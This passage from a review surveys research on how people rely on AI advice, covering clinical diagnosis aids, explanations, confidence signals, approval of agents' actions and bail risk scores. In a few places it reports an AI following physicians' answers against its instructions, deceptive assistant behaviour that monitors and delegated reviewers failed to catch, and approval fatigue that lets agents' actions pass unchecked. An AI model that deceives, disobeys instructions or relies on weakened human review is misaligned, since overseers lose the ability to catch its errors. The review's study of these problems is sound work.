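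The quality of the advice probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues' finding concerns cases in which the AI was wrong, whereas Everett and colleagues planted no errors and used an AI that scored higher than unaided physicians. Suppose that judgment-first review raises the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct from 40% to 50%, and the share of right advice that they override from 5% to 8%. If the advice is 70% accurate, reviewers correct 30 more errors and override 21 more right answers per 1,000 cases, so accuracy rises. If the advice is 90% accurate, they correct only 10 more errors and override 27 more right answers, so accuracy falls.

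This explanation doesn't fit the heart-sound trial, where judgment-first review should have helped most in the last block. Participants who repeatedly committed to an answer and then saw a supposedly excellent AI contradict it may have become discouraged and concluded that they were bad at the task. Those who saw the AI's verdict first had no recorded answer for it to contradict.

Judgment-first review can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had entered them first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. They had instructed the AI to ignore the physician's answers, but it sometimes followed them anyway. A physician who gets their own opinion back learns nothing, and may become more confident for no good reason. The software can prevent this by producing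 its answer before it receives the physician's, even if the physician sees the AI's answer only after giving their own.

### Explanations

An explanation can be a paragraph of reasoning, a highlighted area of a scan or a list of the factors behind a score. Explanations are supposed to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a reviewer who can inspect the reasons should accept good advice and reject bad advice more often. But Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

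*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a deliberately biased model's advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the harm from the wrong advice with any harm the explanations added or prevented, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

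The format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The list gave no clear benefit, but the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

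Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis, or with the first diagnosis on its list. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation itself was right.

| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
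| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The agreement rates support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted about as much wrong advice as those who saw only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group accepted slightly more of the right advice and also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step.

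To check how much this mattered, the researchers looked only at the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, the step-by-step group was still ahead of the diagnosis-only group, by 94% to 90%, but the difference was no longer significant. Step-by-step reasoning did keep an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The evidence that the reasoning itself helped is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence against the list. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything that isn't on it.

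*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a smaller gain. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. With the explanations added, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

### How an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations and the reviewer can tell. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 720 right ones and 160 wrong ones will have convincing explanations. An answer with a convincing explanation is therefore right about 82% of the time. The explanation should hardly change the reviewer's confidence, but a reviewer who finds it persuasive will probably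 become much more confident than 82%.

Members of the public took explanations at face value in Xu and colleagues' experiment. According to Columbia DBMI, explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. If both figures are percentage points, the explained advice would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right more than about 62% of the time.

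The physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this difference to experts' ability to check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Physicians still gained little from the explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

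The content of an explanation may influence people less than it should. HospiMedica adds that participants often found vague or generic rationales more convincing. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) discusses earlier work on "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information but persuade people because they look informative. A hospital that asks its supplier for explanations without testing whether they help staff find errors may get explanations like these.

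Explanations can also change how people see their own role. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had driven each recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this directly reduced how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either belief tended to accept more wrong advice. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but not the beliefs, so the link between these beliefs and accepting wrong advice is only a correlation.

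### Warnings and training

A warning is the easiest of these designs to implement. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments where people sorted images of tissue samples from patients with an invented disease. Participants classified 60 images with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 more without it. The second stage tested whether they had picked up the AI's bias and would repeat its errors.

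In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read about the errors followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias. In the second, a general message that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people picked up. The heart-sound participants had read about their AI's accuracy, and they might have been more alert if they had instead read that it was wrong 4% of the time.

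The third experiment added a group that worked without AI from the start. The warning helped somewhat, but people with AI advice still made more errors than people without it. A hospital would do better to remove a biased tool like this one than to add a warning to it.

A general warning also doesn't identify which suggestions a reviewer should doubt. It lowers trust in all of them, which should reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, similarly, were less willing to use a good model after seeing it make mistakes. Vicente and Matute's main results concern wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much a warning might harm decisions when the tool is usually right.

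Training has a similar weakness if it teaches only that AI makes mistakes. A 20-hour course did not stop flawed ChatGPT advice from lowering the scores of the physicians in Pakistan. Training on a tool's particular mistakes might work better, because it would give reviewers a reason to doubt some recommendations and accept the rest.

### A second signal about each case

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave physicians a separate signal for each case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

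The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and then a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and the average rating determined the colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

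The interval is wide, so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. A single score over all six cases can't show whether the physicians rejected more of the flawed recommendations, accepted more of the sound ones, or did both. The same group got both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The traffic light is itself AI advice, so physicians can over-rely on it too. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a physician without the light catches 50 of the errors. With the light, the physician studies the red cases closely and catches 70% of the errors there, but glances at the green ones and catches only 10%. The result depends on how many errors the light marks red:

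| Errors marked red | Errors marked green | Errors the physician catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 58 |
| 60 | 40 | 46 |
| 40 | 60 | 34 |

The physician catches eight more errors than before with a good light, but fewer with a poor light than with none. A poor light can show green in the cases that most need checking, which discourages the physician from checking them.

Three other models are most likely to miss an error that they would have made themselves. The trial may have made such misses unusually rare, because the researchers wrote the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them. In a hospital, ChatGPT would make the errors itself, and models that learned from similar text may make similar ones. A fairer test would use cases that ChatGPT got wrong and count how many got a green light.

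A model's confidence in its own answers can also fail to show which ones are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured how well confidence separated the right answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, from its wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from a varied set of questions, the model was more confident in the right one about 80% of the time. On 306 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively, the figure was about 50%. A traffic-light display based on the model's confidence would have been no better than random colours on those questions, and rescaling the confidence scores would not have helped.

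### Dividing the question

Reviewers can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram separately follow this principle. It is harder to apply when the AI is better than the reviewer, because a reviewer who doesn't see the AI's answers can't benefit from the correct ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a compromise called subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered each, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's answers. According to the results section they did not, but the description of the screen includes the model's answer beside each smaller question.

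The researchers tested subtask delegation on the same 122 low-confidence questions they had used to test showing people the AI's two leading answers. Delegation gave the right final answer 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working without help and 38.3% for people who saw the two answers.

| Method | Right when the AI alone was right | Right when the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
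| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two AI answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

People who saw the AI's two answers adopted one of them in 61% of the cases where the AI alone was wrong, which is a sign of over-reliance. Subtask delegation seems to have avoided this, but it did not make people better at correcting the AI. Its results in both columns were close to those of people without help, and the differences could be due to chance.

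It worked better on some kinds of question than others. On factual questions that people could look up, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2%. On questions about long texts, it rose from 35.4% to 54.3%, but the model passed only 0.5% of those smaller questions to people, so the gain can't have come from human judgment. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 36.1% to 16.7%.

On the 17 questions about deception, subtask delegation never gave the right answer. The model had split the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People who had sometimes spotted the deception when they read the whole conversation were no longer looking for it. A reviewer who answers only the questions an AI selects depends on the AI to recognise where the problem might be, which is a serious weakness if the review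 is meant to catch what the AI has missed.

The participants were members of the public, and experts might do better, especially in science. Most kinds of question had only a few test items, and the experiment tested only one way of splitting questions. Instructions that kept the original question in view might have prevented the failure on deception.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents often ask users to approve actions, such as editing files or making payments, as they work through a task with many steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that constant requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Checking one action properly may require knowing the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the tools it is using, and agents produce this information faster than people can read it. Even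 experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each proper check takes two minutes, the user would need nearly seven hours, so they will at best glance at most requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating reviewers. Their position paper draws on earlier research and users' own accounts, so it doesn't establish how many harmful actions people approve or how much these measures would help. But the time needed for proper checks is a good reason to limit requests to actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

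### Results and time costs

Most of the time costs below are rough, because few of the trials compared how long each design took.

| Design | Error it targets | Result | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-first review | Over-reliance | Less over-reliance than with explanations (Buçinca and colleagues); no gain with a failing tool (Schlicker and colleagues); no clear difference in overall score with a good one (Everett and colleagues) | About 57 seconds more per case, or 92 among physicians who followed the instructions, in Everett and colleagues' trial |
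| Explanations | Both | Step-by-step reasoning gained 7.2 points over a diagnosis alone, but a list of five made radiologists accept more wrong advice (Spitzer and colleagues) | About 125 more words to read per case for step-by-step reasoning |
| Warnings | Over-reliance | People followed fewer wrong suggestions, but still made more errors than people without AI (Vicente and Matute) | One short message |
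| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Both | 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (Qazi and colleagues) | A glance at each case, plus more if red lights lead to proper checks |
| Subtask delegation | Over-reliance | 26.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people without help (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | About two smaller questions to answer for each original one |
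| Approving an agent's actions | Over-reliance | Approval fatigue, according to a position paper without a trial (Mitchell and colleagues) | Rises with every action that needs approval |

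## Risk scores in real courts: trials and natural experiments

Volunteers in recidivism experiments read short case summaries, and their judgments don't affect real defendants. Studies of working judges don't have that weakness, but they have the selective labels problem, because researchers can observe new arrests only among the defendants whom judges release.

### What jailed defendants would have done

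Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, releases 80 defendants and jails 20. A judge who followed a risk score would also have released 80, but not exactly the same people.

| Defendants | Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | New arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Release | Release | 8 |
| 10 | Release | Jail | 4 |
| 10 | Jail | Release | Unknown |
| 10 | Jail | Jail | Unknown |

The judge's releases led to 12 new arrests. Following the score would have led to 8, plus an unknown number among the ten people whom the judge jailed but who would have been released under the score. The score does better than the judge if that unknown number is below four, and worse if it is above four.

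A researcher could estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same scores. If 15% of them were arrested again, perhaps one or two of the ten jailed defendants would have been too, and the score would seem to do better than the judge. But the judge may have jailed those ten because of something the score leaves out, such as threats in a police report. In that case they were more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the estimate makes the score look better than it is.

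### Two ways round the problem

Researchers can avoid this guess by deciding at random which cases the judge sees a score for. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose a judge hears 2,000 cases, sees the score in a random half of them, and either requires cash bail or releases the defendant without it. Because the split is random, about the same number of people in each half, say 750, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody can observe that number, but it cancels out when researchers compare the two halves.

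| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 570 | +10 |
| Released, new arrest (mistaken release) | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble (unnecessary bail) | 750 − 560 = 190 | 750 − 570 = 180 | −10 |

The judge makes 330 errors either way, so the score has changed some decisions without improving them overall. If the hidden number were 800 instead of 750, unnecessary bail would rise by 50 in both columns and the difference between them would still be 10. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants their scores, some might behave better out of fear, and the comparison would no longer be valid.

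Researchers can measure how much a score helps a judge by randomizing which cases come with one. They learn less about how the score would do alone, because no defendant in such a trial has bail set by the score alone. They can only calculate a range for its performance, as with the ten defendants in the earlier example whose outcomes were unknown.

Another solution is possible in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. The judges then see similar defendants but release different shares of them. If a judge released everybody, researchers could measure the misconduct rate for all defendants. Few judges come close to that, but researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This works as long as the same trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.

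### One judge in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They describe it as the first randomized trial of its kind. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and the recommendation the county's matrix derived from them. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. In about a quarter of these cases, the defendant was arrested again before trial.

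The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and in most of those the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so it had some influence. But the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in roughly two out of three cases even when the judge could not see it, so most of the agreement was not due to the tool.

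Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The rates of unnecessary bail and mistaken release did not clearly change, and the results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. Unnecessary cash bail would have been substantially more common, with no clear drop in mistaken releases. They conclude that the tool alone is less accurate than the judge, but the evidence is firmer for unnecessary bail than for errors overall. The tool's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but not for defendants as a whole. The data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that, the data are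 inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any weighting the researchers tried.

Seeing the recommendation might still have helped the judge in certain cases. The best rule the researchers found was to show it just for defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, which would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. They also asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide from the facts that go into the PSA, and it too required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

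These results come from interim data on about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They also define a correct decision narrowly. Requiring bail counts as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again without it, even if the defendant pays it, goes home and is arrested again anyway.

### How the trial may have changed the judge

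Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a different objection to the Dane County trial, in which a single judge saw the scores only in even-numbered cases. Judges try to treat defendants consistently, so a judge who has scores for only half the defendants may decide to pay little attention to the scores in every case.

In Raji and Liu's simplest model, a judge starts following the tool only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half the cases will find no effect, while a court that uses the tool in every case will see a large one. In their other models, the judge responds less to the tool after seeing it make mistakes, or after a run of high-risk predictions, because the court can act on only a limited number of them. When they simulated such models using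 the Dane County data, changing the trial's design changed the estimated effect of the scores.

The simulations show that a trial's design could affect its results, but not that this judge behaved as simulated. Researchers could test whether the frequency of scores affects judges' responses by recruiting many judges and varying how often each sees a score. If judges who see it in 90% of their cases respond to it more than judges who see it in 30%, the trial in Dane County probably understated the score's influence. Even then, judges who followed the tool more often would not necessarily decide better, since following more of its recommendations in Dane County would have led to more unnecessary bail.

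### Sixty-two judges and their algorithm

The case for giving judges an algorithm rests largely on research into what the algorithm could achieve alone. The best-known example is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which is described in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. They used differences in leniency between judges to deal with selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

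The judges in that study had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than starting with the riskiest. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about risk. In that analysis, whether the algorithm should replace the judges in every case depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

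In these simulations the algorithm decides, but in real courts a judge can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether overruling it helps. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool added up points for age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

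A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, rather than because they disagree about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) that would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

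If the algorithm had released just over 80% of defendants, the misconduct rate among them would have been about 13.8%. A judge who released the same share did worse than the algorithm if the misconduct rate was 16%, and better if it was 12%. The researchers could not observe the algorithm's rate directly, because judges had jailed some of the people it would have released, so they estimated it from the differences between judges with similar defendants.

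On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The standard error is about six points, so the share doing worse could plausibly be anywhere from just under 80% to nearly all. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the later version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although that estimate is less certain.

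The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those released. The 9% figure is too uncertain to take literally. If the true rate for all defendants were two points higher, which is consistent with the data, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%. Even then, the judges would have been only slightly better than chance at identifying risky defendants.

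The main result held under different assumptions. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. Counting only new arrests, or weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society, also made little difference. A more complex machine-learning model would have beaten 95% of judges.

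### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The split is rough because most judges heard too few cases to be assessed individually with confidence. But it reflects real differences between judges, since their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

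The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar points on the risk scale, so a court couldn't find its weaker reviewers by looking for high override rates. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other characteristic had a clear effect, including years of experience, a law degree, gender, race and political party.

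The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, even though those facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors or a violent charge against an adult, both of which did predict it. For defendants with the same risk score, they required money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges, who more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. Money bail is hard to set well without knowing what a defendant can afford, which the risk report did not include.

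Shocking cases also affected the weaker judges more. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard a case in which police had arrested the defendant for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. One defendant's crime is almost no evidence about the next defendant, but it vividly reminds a judge what a mistaken release can lead to.

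These differences are correlations, and some of the estimates are imprecise. But both groups had the same extra information, which seems to have made most judges' decisions worse. Giving a reviewer more facts about a defendant therefore doesn't guarantee better overrides.

### Why the two courts point different ways

In Dane County, the judge did better than the tool at avoiding unnecessary bail, while in the mid-Atlantic city the tool did better than nine in ten judges. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two comparisons measure different things.

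| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1 | 62 |
| Tool | PSA and the county's matrix | The city's own scoring system |
| What researchers varied or used | Whether the judge saw the score | Which judge got the case |
| How they tested the tool alone | At the county's own cut-off for cash bail | At each judge's own release rate |
| Main result | No clear gain from seeing the score, and more unnecessary bail if the tool decided | 90% of judges did worse than the tool |

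A tool that ranks defendants by risk better than a judge does can still recommend more unnecessary bail if its cut-off is set low enough. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest if released. A judge requires bail from 25 people, 10 of whom would be arrested, so 15 bail decisions are unnecessary. Of the 25 people the tool ranks as riskiest, 13 would be arrested. But the county has set the cut-off so that the tool recommends bail for 40 people, 18 of whom would be arrested, so 22 of its recommendations are unnecessary. The comparison in Dane County would count those 22 against the tool, while the method in the mid-Atlantic city would first lower the tool's bail rate to match the judge's.

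Dane County's recommendations were harsher than its judge's decisions, so this could explain some of the difference. A court in this position should probably change the matrix before giving up on the score. The published comparison doesn't hold the release rate constant, so we don't know whether that would have been enough in Dane County.

The judges also had different opportunities to improve on the risk score. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before seeing the defendant. Hearings lasted under five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never there. Judges who learn more at the hearing may have better reasons to override. Also, only one judge was studied in Dane County, and that judge could have been comparable to the city's top 10%.

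Neither study answers the other's main question. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the tool, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. They might have done even worse, in which case the tool helped them even though they misused it.

### When the recommendation changes and the prediction doesn't

A tool can influence a judge by supplying information or by recommending a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates these two effects using a law Kentucky introduced in June 2011. Judges there could already find out whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but did not change how the score was calculated.

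With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The recommendation followed automatically from a risk level judges could already ask for, so it should have changed nothing if judges cared only about the prediction.

That 15-point rise may overstate the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored before. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. A score of 13 meant moderate risk and came with a recommendation, while a score of 14 meant high risk and came with none. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above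 it. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, when neither group got a recommendation but those above the cut-off were labelled high risk and more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

Albright made a similar comparison at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The result suggests that judges used risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line where the recommendation changes avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%. The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so the gap measured for that period is noisy.

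A separate check that avoids much of this arithmetic uses defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognise them as low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the release looks like a mistake, and the judge may lose votes at the next election. A judge who followed the recommendation can shift the blame to the legislature. The results fit this account, but Albright did not measure how much judges worried about blame. They may also have felt they owed the legislature some deference, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although a reason could be as short as "flight risk".

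The Kentucky results measure influence on judges, not whether the extra lenient decisions were good ones. Judges also often overrode the law's recommendation against money bail, still requiring it from more than half of the people to whom the recommendation applied. Stevenson (2018) had earlier studied the law's overall effects and was among the first to stress how far an algorithm's results in practice can differ from those expected in theory.

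A change in the opposite direction had a larger effect on US immigration detention. Albright cites work by Hausman (2024) on a risk tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to decide whom to detain. After the agency removed the tool's release recommendations, release rates fell by 50%. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate their effects. Officers may also have read the change as a sign of what the agency wanted, which would make it as much an instruction as advice.

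### Judges who follow the tool more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, judges who follow recommendations more should get better results than judges who follow them less. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organisation RAND. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

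Judges who followed the tool often released over three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. But the recidivism rate among all defendants assigned to each group was the same, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who followed the tool more. Counting all assigned defendants, including those in jail, avoids the selective labels problem, because the researchers don't need to know what a jailed person would have done if released. They only need the two groups of judges to have had similar defendants, which may not have been the case, since the area a judge represents helped to predict how often the judge followed the tool.

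Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who seldom followed the tool could release more people without harming public safety if they followed it more often. This agrees with the mid-Atlantic results, where judges jailed many people who would have caused no trouble. The conclusion applies only to recommendations to release. A court whose tool recommends bail too readily, as Dane County's may have, would have no reason to expect the same benefit.

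In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice. A defendant's age, marital status and job were linked to a more lenient sentence than the tool implied, while Black defendants got longer ones. Unlike bail judges, sentencing judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a lenient departure isn't necessarily a mistake. The racial gap is harder to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain it.

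Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. But they assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning some of them, reoffending would have risen by more than the estimate.

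Across a wider set of studies, the average effects of risk tools look favourable, but the evidence is unreliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). The review calls these reductions small, although an odds ratio of 0.63 would cut an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a stronger reason for caution than the size of the effects.

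### Do courts over-rely on risk scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance in courts, and they think it should ease fears of automation bias among judges. They cite the high override rates, the lack of any clear effect in Dane County, and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the Virginia tool's influence shrank over time.

High override rates show that judges don't follow the tools blindly. They are weaker evidence against over-reliance, because a judge could override 30% of recommendations and still accept most of the bad ones. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, but most of the judges chose their overrides so poorly that they can't have reliably caught the tool's errors.

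The Dane County trial allows a more direct test, which counts the defendants for whom the tool recommends cash bail but whom the judge releases and who then stay out of trouble. In each of these cases, the judge rejected a wrong recommendation. If, for example, the count is 90 when the judge can't see the recommendation and 80 when the judge can, seeing it has led to unnecessary bail for ten people. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference. This supports the review, but the result comes from one judge and only part of a modest sample, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

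Other results suggest that a recommendation can sway judges beyond the information it contains. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. Defendants just either side of that score differ little in risk, so much of the drop probably comes from the recommendation itself. In Kentucky, judges became more lenient with people they would have recognised as low risk even without the tool. In both places, a badly chosen cut-off would probably have pushed many decisions in the wrong direction, even though judges overrode the tool every day.

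The decline in the tool's influence in Virginia is evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves. But it concerns one tool in one state, and a loss of influence is an improvement only if the advice was poor. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following the advice would have kept more people out of prison with a slight increase in reoffending, which was close to what the legislature wanted. The studies in courts give stronger evidence that judges reject useful advice than that they accept bad advice, partly because rejected advice is easier to count.

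The finding may not apply to officials who work under closer direction than judges. A judge can ignore a county's matrix and keep the job, but an immigration officer works for the agency that sets the tool's recommendations. Releases at ICE halved after the agency removed the tool's option to recommend release.

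## AI tools in real clinics: trials and usage records

Many clinical tools do nothing until a clinician opens them, whereas a bail judge usually gets the risk score along with the case. Other clinical tools interrupt so often that clinicians dismiss them out of habit. Trials in working clinics and software logs have recorded clinicians both leaving tools unused and dismissing them, but rarely establish whether the clinician was right.

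### An AI stethoscope that few practices kept using

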